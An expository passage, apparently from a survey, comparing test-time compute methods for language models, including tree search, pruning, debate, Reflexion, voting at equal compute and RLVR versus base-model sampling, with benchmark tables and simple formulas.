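Tree search needs an accurate scorer because errors can compound across steps. Suppose a solution takes eight steps, only one branch at each step can lead to the answer, and the scorer keeps the right branch 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, the right branch survives all eight decisions with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. At 99% accuracy per decision, the figure is 92%. Reranking complete answers requires only one decision. Scoring errors do less harm when the search keeps several branches or the problem has many routes to the answer, but the scorer then also has less room to improve the result.

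An experiment by Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, inadvertently illustrates the value of a good scorer. They had no reward model that could judge partial solutions to physics problems, so they had the model complete each partial solution five times and scored it by the share of answers that matched the answer key. With these scores, Monte Carlo tree search achieved an average accuracy of 23.7% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 14.7% for repeated sampling, and 32.6% compared with 24.0% with Qwen3-32B. Users have no answer key, so these results show what tree search could do with a much better scorer. On mathematics, where they used an ordinary process reward model, the same search usually did slightly worse than repeated sampling.

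### Correct paths that the search discards

Even a strong scorer can reject a correct solution. In the crossword experiment, GPT-4 sometimes ruled out branches because it did not recognise a rare word. For example, it treated "agend", an old form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda".

Yao and colleagues measured the effect of pruning by turning it off. With pruning, the search found the correct solutions to seven of the 20 crosswords but returned only four of them. Without pruning, the search found four and returned only one, and the share of correct words fell from 60% to 41.5%. Three of those four were crosswords that the pruned search had not solved within its limit of 100 steps. Pruning therefore eliminated some correct solutions but saved enough effort to be worthwhile overall.

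Beam search makes such errors permanent because it deletes every partial solution that misses the cut. Tran and colleagues tried keeping all of them, but this alone is not enough because the highest-scoring partial solutions and their continuations still fill the beam. Their method, Subpool Selection, draws a random subset of everything generated so far and extends the best members of that subset. An older partial solution can be extended when the draw leaves out the ones that outrank it.

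The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems and the average number of tokens generated per problem. Best-of-32 and the tree searches all used a process reward model.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Tokens | Phi-4-mini | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 32 samples | 50.2% | 24,949 | 44.4% | 22,303 |
| Best-of-32 | 52.6% | 24,865 | 45.2% | 22,303 |
| Beam search | 52.1% | 35,254 | 46.8% | 30,578 |
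| Monte Carlo tree search | 47.4% | 28,297 | 43.9% | 28,695 |
| Subpool Selection | 54.7% | 16,314 | 47.8% | 11,586 |

For Qwen, ordinary beam search used 42% more tokens than best-of-32 and was no more accurate. Both methods' accuracy was far below the 67.0% coverage of 32 independent samples. The new method did better than either with fewer tokens, so search was worthwhile once it could reverse early decisions.

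The clearest evidence that permanent deletion does harm comes from a related method, which chooses partial solutions at random in proportion to their weighted scores. Allowing this method to return to older partial solutions raised Qwen's average accuracy from 51.1% to 53.8%, with almost exactly the same number of tokens. Tran and colleagues did not count how often the deleted partial solutions could have led to correct answers, so the 2.7-point gain measures the harm only indirectly.

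Other evidence supports early pruning as a way to save time. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that solutions with a low score on the first step rarely ended with a high one. This pattern shows when a search can stop without missing any solutions that would have scored high enough to be accepted. It is not evidence that the rejected solutions were wrong, because a standard way to score a whole solution is to multiply the scores of its steps. Each step scores at most 1, so a low first score guarantees a low final score even if the solution is correct.

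Kim and colleagues also found that Monte Carlo tree search used fewer tokens than beam search and was slightly more accurate, whereas in the table it was clearly less accurate. Monte Carlo tree search is hard to run in parallel because its iterations depend on one another, so users may face long waits. Kim and colleagues ran some iterations at the same time and abandoned unpromising searches, which cut the waiting time of the slowest requests by a factor of up to 2.83 without reducing accuracy.

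### Fixed token budgets

A search can also fail by spending its budget badly. If it keeps opening new branches until the tokens run out, it may never finish the good ones. Miyamoto and colleagues changed the selection rule of Monte Carlo tree search to take account of the remaining budget. They define

ρ = 1 − (tokens used / token budget)

which falls from 1 to 0 during the search. Multiplying the exploration term in the selection formula by ρ makes the search less inclined to try neglected branches as the budget runs down. A bonus for longer partial solutions grows at the same time, and the search becomes less likely to open new branches.

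The experiments tested the method with budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 output tokens per problem. The table shows accuracy on the hardest MATH-500 problems and on two years of AIME, averaged over the three budgets.

| Model and benchmark | Repeated sampling | Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search | Budget-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.7% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 4.8% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
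| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 66.6% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 16.7% | 16.3% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 76.5% | 75.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Ordinary tree search beat repeated sampling in only one of the six comparisons. The budget-guided version beat it in all six, by between 0.7 and 3.9 points. These gains are modest, and the token count excludes the computation used by the reward model, which tree search has to run on every partial solution. Nearly all of the reward model's scores were also close to the top or bottom of the scale. It could reject poor partial solutions but helped little in ranking the better ones.

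Mahila, Maurya and colleagues studied why some tree searches respond poorly to a larger token budget in *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (2026). They tested two methods based on Tree of Thoughts with budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens per problem, using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

The first, DPTS, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search and was slow to reach complete answers. With the smaller model and 3,000 tokens, it reached one on only 29.4% of the MATH-500 problems. With 10,000 tokens, it reached one on 71.2%, and its accuracy rose from 23.4% to 45.5%. Much of this gain came from completing answers to more problems.

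The second, SSDP, saves tokens by merging similar branches. It converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treats two steps as duplicates if their similarity exceeds 0.75. SSDP used about 2,000 tokens on average, whatever its token budget. On GSM8K with the smaller model, 1,308 of the 1,319 searches at the lowest budget ended because no branches were left to extend, and accuracy stayed around 23% to 25% at every budget. With this threshold, SSDP probably merged steps that were different.

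Mahila and colleagues did not compare either method with ordinary sampling, which might have scored higher. SSDP scored 56.6% on GSM8K with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, while the older Llama 3 model of the same size averaged 77% with single samples in the logs that Bay and Yearick analysed. A search that scores below a single response wastes its extra computation, but the prompts differed, so the gap is only a rough indication.

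### Planning with formal rules

Some planning problems have rules precise enough for a program to replace the unreliable scorer. In Blocksworld, for example, a hand can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. A plan checker simulates a plan one action at a time and rejects it if an action breaks a rule or the final arrangement does not match the goal.

Karthik Valmeekam, Matthew Marquez and Subbarao Kambhampati compared self-criticism with an external plan checker in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023). On 100 Blocksworld problems, GPT-4 produced 40 correct plans without feedback. The number rose to 55 when a second GPT-4 prompt criticised each plan and the model revised it until the critic approved, and to 88 when the external checker replaced the critic. The GPT-4 critic erred mainly by being too lenient, approving 38 of the 45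 final plans that were wrong.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) developed this into a general design. The language model proposes a plan, external checkers list the plan's errors, and the software adds them to the prompt for the next attempt. With up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 82% of the paper's Blocksworld problems.

Each round gives the model another attempt as well as feedback, so the 82% alone does not show that the model learned from its mistakes. Kaya Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati separated the two effects in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, also in 2024. Asking again until the checker accepted an answer gave most of the benefit of more elaborate feedback. The gain therefore came mostly from extra attempts and a checker that could identify correct answers.

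*Thought of Search*, published by Michael Katz and colleagues in 2024, uses a language model only to write code for the search. For a whole class of problems, the model writes one function to list every situation that can follow from a given one and another to test whether a situation meets the goal. A conventional search program then uses these functions on each problem without calling the model again.

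The Game of 24 shows how many model calls this can save. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair has at most six results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), which gives up to 36 first steps. With at most 18 second steps and six third steps, there are at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences. A computer can try them all in a moment, while Tree of Thoughts needed hundreds of model calls and still missed 26 of 100 games. Katz and colleagues report 100% accuracy on four sets of problems, including the Game of 24 and Blocksworld, after a few calls to the model for each set, though people helped by pointing out errors in the code. The approach also requires rules that someone can write as a program, which excludes most problems stated in ordinary language.

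Reasoning models have since made search unnecessary for simple planning problems. In late 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems with a single response each. It solved 52.8% when they replaced the names of the actions and objects with unrelated words, which leaves the logic unchanged. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a well-established planning program. GPT-5 also did worse when the names were meaningless, though the drop was smaller than for earlier models. A plan checker is still useful because it catches incorrect plans and takes almost no compute.

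### Whether search still helps reasoning models

A reasoning model does part of what a tree search does when it drops bad approaches within a single response. It also writes far more text, so a small budget leaves little room for search. Miyamoto and colleagues turned off Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode for this reason.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning*, tested Gambit, a search method for long responses. Gambit starts 256 responses to a problem and regularly ranks them with a small scorer, which adds little computation because it uses the model's internal activations. It replaces the 16 lowest-ranked responses with new continuations of the 16 highest-ranked. Gambit branches only from responses that are at least 12,000 tokens long, because earlier scores are unreliable. It chooses its final answer by a vote weighted by the scores.

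The STEP baseline uses the same scorer and stops weak responses but doesn't branch from strong ones, so comparing against it helps to separate the benefit of branching from that of stopping weak responses. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 HMMT, a difficult mathematics contest for high-school students, with tokens per problem (in millions) in brackets.

| Model | Vote over 256 | STEP | Gambit |
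|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 50.8% (7.62) | 61.7% (4.02) | 65.0% (3.00) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 55.8% (8.47) | 63.3% (4.15) | 65.6% (3.05) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 56.7% (5.43) | 56.7% (2.75) | 58.3% (1.72) |

For the Qwen model, scoring and dropping weak responses accounted for 10.9 of the 14.2 points gained over voting, and branching accounted for the other 3.3. On AIME 2025, where voting already reached 86.7%, Gambit gained 3.3 points, or one more problem out of 30. Token use fell more consistently. Across all five benchmarks and three models, Gambit used 20% to 69% fewer tokens than voting, partly because new branches reuse the text they start from.

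External search therefore still helps small reasoning models, mostly by reducing computation and by raising accuracy a few points on hard problems. These models have at most 14 billion parameters, and much stronger ones may recover from their own bad starts often enough to need less help.

Continuing from a good partial solution can still greatly improve accuracy on a single problem. On one hard AIME problem, 6.2% of independent responses were correct. When Yang and colleagues paused 64 responses midway and continued only the highest-ranked one in 64 different ways, 87.5% of the continuations were correct. They chose this problem as an illustration and warn that relying on one partial solution can also lead the model confidently to a wrong answer. The Qwen model's responses on AIME 2025 averaged about 23,500 tokens, and in the main experiments Gambit could not branch until about halfway through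 a typical response.

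## Comparisons at equal computing cost

A method that calls a model twenty times has up to twenty chances to reach the right answer. Comparing it with a single response mixes the effect of those extra chances with any benefit of the method itself. A fairer comparison is with plain sampling that uses the same twenty calls and selects an answer by vote.

Whether multi-agent debate appears to help depends on the baseline. In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and then answer again. After a set number of rounds, the system returns the most common answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalysed five-agent debates that Choi and colleagues had run on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, debate was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single response and 74.7% for a vote over the five answers the agents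 gave before reading one another's. Compared with that vote, the discussion used extra calls and lowered accuracy by about three points.

Across the nine published studies in the same audit, a multi-agent system beat a single response at temperature zero in 123 comparisons. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared against a baseline that also drew several samples. Such a test can be informative even if the two sides don't use exactly the same amount of compute. If a baseline does at least as well with no more compute, the method has added nothing. To demonstrate a gain, the method has to beat a baseline that uses at least as much compute as it does.

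### Calls, tokens, dollars and waiting time

The number of plain samples that a debate should face depends on the unit of cost. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and each agent reads the other agents' latest answers before every round after the first. If r is the share of a plain sample's tokens that the model writes (the rest being the prompt), the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r samples

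The first term is the number of calls. The second covers the answers the agents read, since each of the K agents reads K − 1 answers in every round after the first.

A debate with six agents and three rounds takes 18 calls but uses as many tokens as 18 + 60r samples, where r is the response's share of the tokens in one sample. If prompts and responses are equally long, that is 48 samples. At GPT-4o mini's prices, where reading a token costs a quarter as much as writing one, the same debate costs as much as 30 samples. Sampling is also faster, because the samples can all run at once while the three rounds must run in sequence.

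Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, built a strategy to show how misleading it can be to compare methods by number of calls. With 15 calls per problem, the strategy seemed to beat voting on MATH, but each call produced about four responses, so it used about 60 responses per problem. When both used the same number of tokens, it never beat voting.

### Debate and Reflexion against a plain vote

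Two other methods build on earlier attempts. In Reflexion, a model answers and an evaluator judges the answer. If the answer fails, the model writes a note on what went wrong and tries again with the note in its prompt. In self-refinement, the model criticises and revises its own answer, usually for several rounds.

Wang and colleagues compared debate, Reflexion and several other strategies with a vote over ordinary chains of thought. They allowed up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. The vote used 20 samples, the debate had six agents and three rounds, and Reflexion could make ten attempts with a note between attempts. Three of the other strategies had the model plan before solving, break the question into easier ones, or use its earlier answers as hints. The tests used 100 questions from each of five datasets: GSM8K, MATH, TheoremQA (university-level problems), CSQA (common sense)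 and HotpotQA.

Plain voting usually matched or beat the other strategies when given the same amount of computation. The main exception was HotpotQA, where it only matched debate and Reflexion, and did worse than asking the model to plan first and then voting over the results. A gap of a few points on 100 questions could easily be chance, but voting also did well in further tests with Mistral, Llama 2 and Mixtral models, all of which are now old.

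The first six calls of a six-agent debate are independent samples, so the results at that stage were identical to voting. In later rounds, accuracy rose more slowly than it did with further independent samples, and the agents' answers became less varied with each round. Agents that read the same wrong answer can all adopt it.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple condition for when another round helps the average agent. Let a be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right during a round, and b the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. If a share p of agents is right beforehand, the round changes that share by

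(1 − p) × a − p × b

which is negative when p exceeds a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 75%. A round would raise accuracy from 60% to 66% but lower it from 90% to 84%. The formula treats a and b as constants, although in a real debate they probably depend on how many of the other agents are right.

Debate might help more when each agent has different evidence, since agents with the same prompt have no new facts to share. In *PACE*'s experiment with divided evidence, debate beat a set of samples that used less compute but scored below random guessing among four options, so the agents evidently failed to combine their evidence.

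Most of Reflexion's benefit came from accurate feedback on which answers were wrong. When Wang and colleagues used the answer key to tell the model whether it was right, Reflexion beat voting by a wide margin. It lost that advantage when GPT-4 judged the answers instead. On MATH, GPT-4 approved 91% of correct answers but rejected only 46% of wrong ones, and on GSM8K it rejected only 16% of wrong ones.

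### An exception in the Game of 24

Tree of Thoughts, the search method from the previous section, clearly beat plain sampling on the Game of 24 with GPT-4. The table gives Wang and colleagues' results for 100 games. The first column of figures counts games where the method's top answer was right, and the second counts games where any of its answers was right.

| Model | Method | Top answer right | Any answer right |
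|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Tree of Thoughts | 74 | 76 |
| GPT-4 | 100 chains of thought | 17 | 56 |
| GPT-3.5 | Tree of Thoughts | 25 | 35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 chains of thought | 4 | 46 |

The search solved more games than plain sampling for less money when GPT-3.5 scored the partial solutions. This version cost $0.34 per game and solved 72 games, while the full search with GPT-4 cost about $1.60 per game. Yao and colleagues had paid $0.47 per game for 100 chains of thought at GPT-4's 2023 prices. Good scoring was essential, since choosing partial solutions at random reduced the number of games solved from 76 to 4.

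With GPT-3.5, plain sampling beat Tree of Thoughts by 46 games to 35 when a checker could pick out any correct answer. Without a checker, Tree of Thoughts would have won by 25 games to 4. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that sampling is better for weaker models therefore applies only when a checker is available.

### Voting curves that cross

Even when two prompts use the same compute per sample, the one that does better with a single response may do worse when many responses are put to a vote. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling*, tested eight strategies with six models on six benchmarks. The strategies included direct questions, plain chain of thought, debate, self-refinement and prompts that asked the model to recall general principles or similar problems. The models were small or inexpensive ones from 2024, such as Llama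 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. Some elaborate prompts scored higher with few samples, but plain chain of thought had the best average score for every model once there were enough samples.

On one GSM8K question, when the prompt asked for general principles first, the model gave the correct answer with probability 0.64 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.35 and 0.01. With plain chain of thought, the probabilities were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

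For three votes, let p₁ be the probability of the correct answer and p₂ and p₃ those of the wrong ones. The correct answer wins outright if it gets at least two votes, which has probability 3p₁² − 2p₁³. All three answers get one vote each with probability 6p₁p₂p₃, and a random choice then picks the correct one a third of the time. This gives

chance of a correct vote = 3p₁² − 2p₁³ + 2p₁p₂p₃

The same reasoning for five votes gives a longer formula.

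| Prompt | One vote | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles first (0.64, 0.35, 0.01) | 64.0% | 70.9% | 75.7% |
| Plain chain of thought (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 60.0% | 69.6% | 76.9% |

The first prompt starts ahead because it is more likely to give the correct answer. Plain chain of thought overtakes it because its errors are divided between two answers, so the probability of the correct answer exceeds that of the most common wrong answer by 0.4, compared with 0.29 for the first prompt. The accuracy of both prompts approaches 100% with enough votes. The reversal is sharper if the most common answer from the prompt with the higher single-sample accuracy is wrong. With enough votes, a prompt that is right 40% of the time but gives one wrong answer 50% of the time is less accurate than one that is right only 30% of the time but gives no single wrong answer more than 20%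 of the time.

Liu and colleagues suggest that elaborate prompts steer the model towards particular lines of reasoning, which concentrates its errors. That is plausible, but they estimate that with unlimited votes, plain chain of thought would lead the next-best prompt by only 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on the model. About 80% of the results for individual models and benchmarks followed the overall pattern. One exception was Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, where plain chain of thought led from three to ten votes, but the prompt about general principles led from twenty onwards. The experiment gives stronger support for using plain chain of thought as a low-compute default than for the claim that elaborate prompts are harmful. It left out very long runs of debate, self-refinement and Tree of Thoughts because of their cost.

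Choosing the best prompt for each question could bring much larger gains. When Liu and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the prompt and to stop voting on questions where it would hurt, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MATH-500 with ten samples rose from 15.2% to 61.0%. Models could not make these choices themselves. When Qwen2.5-7B was asked to pick a prompt, it chose plain chain of thought for 99.7% of questions, and its accuracy hardly changed.

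### A small model with many samples or a large model with one

Tests at equal compute can also compare models of different sizes. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, made this comparison with a version of Google's PaLM 2 on MATH. They divided the questions into five groups by difficulty for the model, which they measured by drawing 2,048 samples per question.

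The best method depended on the difficulty of the question. With up to 256 generations per question, beam search guided by a process reward model consistently beat best-of-N on moderately hard questions. On easy questions, a larger budget made beam search worse, apparently because the search found solutions that the reward model scored too highly. Some of these solutions repeated useless steps, and others were only one or two steps long. No method made much progress on the hardest group of questions.

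Snell and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to revise its answers, because prompting alone did not work well, so this part of the study did not use a fixed model. A series of revisions narrowly beat the same number of parallel samples. Accuracy on easy questions was highest when the whole budget went to revisions, while hard questions needed a mix of revisions and parallel samples. The model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so the system had to choose among all the answers in a series instead of returning the last.

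Choosing the method by difficulty reached about the same accuracy as best-of-N with up to four times fewer generations, for example 16 instead of 64. However, this count excludes the 2,048 samples used to measure difficulty, which is 32 times as many as the 64 generations. The saving holds only if a system can judge difficulty with much less computation.

To compare model sizes, Snell and colleagues counted training as well as use. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each training token, and generating text takes about 2 per parameter for each token. If a larger model has M times as many parameters and trains on the same data, the smaller model can match its total cost by multiplying its own generation by

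M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime divided by the number of training tokens. The larger model in the experiment had about 14 times as many parameters and gave one answer at temperature zero. At R = 0.16, the formula allows the smaller model about 258 times as much generation, but at R = 22 it allows only about 16 times as much.

The smaller model with extra samples or revisions generally did better on easy and medium questions, or when R was low. The larger model did better on the hardest questions and, when R was high, on a wider range of difficult ones. Someone choosing between two existing models can ignore the compute used to train them, so at equal compute the smaller model can generate only M times as many tokens as the larger one. That case is closest to R = 22, the least favourable to the smaller model of the three values Snell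 and colleagues tested.

Wu and colleagues counted only the cost of generating answers. On GSM8K, small Pythia models were the best choice at low budgets, but their accuracy levelled off sooner than that of larger models, which then overtook them. On MATH-500, the mathematics model Llemma-7B matched Llemma-34B with about half as many operations and stayed ahead until it had drawn 128 samples.

That saving probably disappears once scoring is counted. A 34-billion-parameter reward model scored the samples from both models. The published operation counts seem to leave this scoring out, because they give a sample from the larger model 4.8 times as many operations as one from the smaller, almost exactly the ratio of their sizes. A model uses about as many operations to read a solution as to write one, so generating and scoring a sample would take 41 units of computation with the smaller model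 (7 + 34) and 68 with the larger (34 + 34). To use half of the counted operations, the smaller model draws about 2.4 times as many samples, so its total with scoring is roughly 1.5 times the larger model's.

The advantage of REBASE, Wu and colleagues' tree search, is more secure, since ordinary weighted voting also runs the reward model on its samples. REBASE gives higher-scoring partial solutions more continuations. With Llemma-7B, it reached 46.8% on MATH-500 with 32 solutions, compared with 45.5% for a weighted vote over 256 samples, which took nearly seven times as many operations. Almost all of the gain came from harder problems.

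Developers can also plan for repeated sampling when they train a model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimises the training budget and the number of samples together. As its title indicates, joint optimisation favours training a model on more data than would be best if only the computation used in training counted.

### Several responses or longer reasoning

A reasoning model can use a given number of tokens to produce several separate responses or to do more work on one. Recent studies reach different conclusions about which is better, partly because they extend the reasoning in different ways and equalize different measures of computation.

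*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that, with 16,000 tokens per question, separate responses generated in parallel were about 22% more accurate than a single response repeatedly extended with the word "Wait". The tests used small models trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs. This is evidence against forcing a model to continue after it has finished, but it doesn't show that a model should reason less in the first place.

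*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent solutions with solutions written in series, where the model saw its earlier work before answering again. Independent solutions did better on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench with Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models. Both methods produced the same number of solutions, but the series used fewer tokens because the models thought much less on later attempts. The gap might therefore be smaller at equal token counts.

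Gu and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap. The best-supported one is that the models kept repeating themselves. On one AIME problem whose answer is 735, Qwen3-14B gave nearly the same faulty argument and the same answer, 147, in its seventh and eighth attempts. When the researchers showed the models every failed test, including hidden ones that users would not normally have, Gemini and a 14-billion-parameter model did as well in series as in parallel. Selection was not the main cause, because the gap remained when the researchers chose among the solutions in a series by the same vote or tests as the independent ones. Prompt length was not the main cause either, because adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code hardly changed Gemini's accuracy.

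Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, found instead that revising in series beat separate samples at equal token limits in 43 of 45 comparisons across five open models. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six attempts in series and 30.0% with a vote over six separate attempts, a gap of 14 problems out of 30 that is too large to be chance.

The token limit is a likely explanation. Each attempt could use at most 4,096 tokens, while responses from a small Qwen reasoning model in the Gambit experiments averaged about 23,500 on the same exam. The limit probably cut off many separate attempts before they reached an answer, whereas an attempt in a series could continue from the previous one. The results on GPQA, whose questions usually need less working, support this explanation. For gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2, the difference there ranged from 0.5 points in favour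 of separate attempts to 4.1 points in favour of the series.

Refinement can also outperform parallel generation at much larger budgets. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model trained for competitive programming repeatedly checked and revised its solutions. At about 160,000 tokens per problem, it reached roughly 49% accuracy this way, compared with 45% for parallel generation, though parallel generation took less time. The best results came from running up to 16 threads at once, each with 16 rounds of checking and revision. This used up to 7.6 million tokens per problem.

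Some tasks need a long chain of dependent steps, which voting over short answers can't replace. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this with a Gemma 3 model, comparing a chain of thought with a vote over answers given without written reasoning, using enough votes to match the chain's token count. On tasks that required carrying out many steps correctly, voting helped only slightly, while the chain of thought helped a great deal.

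Dividing one chain of reasoning among several agents also brings little benefit when the amount of computation is the same. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single call with five multi-agent designs, including debate and a design in which a judge chose among independent workers' answers. The questions required combining facts from several sources, and all systems had the same limit on thinking tokens in each comparison. The single call was the best or statistically tied with the best at every limit except the lowest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

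Systems given the same budget may use different amounts of it. When Tran and Kiela requested larger budgets from Gemini 2.5, the visible reasoning from a single call stopped growing well below the limit. Multi-agent systems produced more visible reasoning with the same nominal budget because they made several calls. Asking the single agent to analyse ambiguities before answering often improved its accuracy, so some apparent gains from multiple agents may come from using more of the budget.

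In these experiments, longer reasoning tends to do better when a response would otherwise end too early or when the model receives informative feedback. Separate samples do better when the model has already finished and would mostly repeat its earlier answer.

### Costs that the comparisons leave out

Most plots of accuracy against computation leave out the computation used to find good settings. *SETS* (2025), which combines self-checking with self-correction, tries different numbers of samples and correction rounds and plots the best accuracy at each budget, without counting the computation used to try the other settings. Choosing settings by their scores on the test questions also favors those that scored well by chance, as happens with prompts in a prompt search. Snell and colleagues avoided this second problem by choosing settings on one half of the questions and measuring accuracy on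 the other.

Some comparisons also leave out the work of checking. In the Game of 24, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the scorer cut the bill by 79%, so GPT-4's scoring accounted for at least that share. Token counts exclude the computing used to run a software project's tests and the labour of writing them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore records calls to test suites and other tools separately from tokens, money and waiting time.

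Majority voting doesn't work for essays, proofs or software patches, so we can infer little about these tasks from a tie between debate and voting on arithmetic. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a baseline for them in which the model writes several independent drafts, and one further call takes all the drafts as input and selects or combines them. If a debate did better with the same number of tokens, that would show that its later rounds added something beyond the benefit of extra drafts.

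## Experiments that set sampling against training

Voting, search and debate use computation when the model answers a question. A developer can also use computation beforehand to train the model to do better on its first attempt. If the model already gives the right answer in one sample out of a hundred, training might only make that answer more common, and drawing more samples from the original model would reveal the same ability. But sampling from the original model can't replace training that lets it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

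### How RLVR changes a model

RLVR starts from what researchers call the base model. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the most common algorithm, the model writes a group of responses to each training problem, often eight. A program gives each response a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response:

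advantage of response i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

It adjusts the weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of the eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When each response has a 1% chance of being right, all eight are wrong 92% of the time.

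With RLVR, the model therefore learns mostly from solutions it can already find. Many researchers suspect for this reason that RLVR only sharpens the model, moving probability towards responses that were already likely. They could be wrong, because the model uses the same weights for every problem, and training on one can help it solve others.

### Base models catch up with enough samples

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual problems, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version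 by about nine points at 128 samples.

In a controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, coverage with 256 samples | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, coverage with 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
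| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled pass@1 and hardly changed coverage. This is good evidence that the early gain came from making existing solutions more common, but weaker evidence that RLVR shrinks what a model can do. All six algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried gave slightly higher coverage than the base model on MATH-500. Coverage clearly fell with longer training, and by step 450 it had dropped by about 43 of the 821 Omni-MATH test problems.

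The overlap in which problems the models solved is also evidence for sharpening. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed. The AIME figures call for caution because a thousand random guesses per problem would get about 19 of the 30 right at least once.

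To check whether lucky guesses explained the result, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME questions that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning. They then read the solutions that reached the correct answer on the hardest remaining questions. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought on five of six problems, and the trained model on four of six. The curves also crossed on programming benchmarks, where a guess almost never passes. Lucky guesses are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although six problems is a very small sample.

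Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's responses, gave a different result. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning had higher coverage than its base model at every number of samples. The teacher's text can contain methods that the student would almost never produce by itself.

### Lucky guesses, short training and hidden gains

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that ordinary coverage overstates the ability of base models because it includes lucky answers. They counted a sample only if its answer was correct and a judge model approved its reasoning. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B scored higher than its base model at every number of samples up to 1,024. The judge was an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model. They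 checked its reliability by hand, but other models had been poor at judging reasoning in an earlier audit.

Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours valid reasoning. Let v be the share of responses with valid reasoning, a the chance that valid reasoning gives the right answer, b the same chance for invalid reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantage of a valid response is

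(1 − v)(a − b) / σ

which is positive whenever a exceeds b. But the proof needs groups that contain both right and wrong answers, so it covers problems that the model can already solve sometimes. Making valid reasoning more common on those problems is also what sharpening would do.

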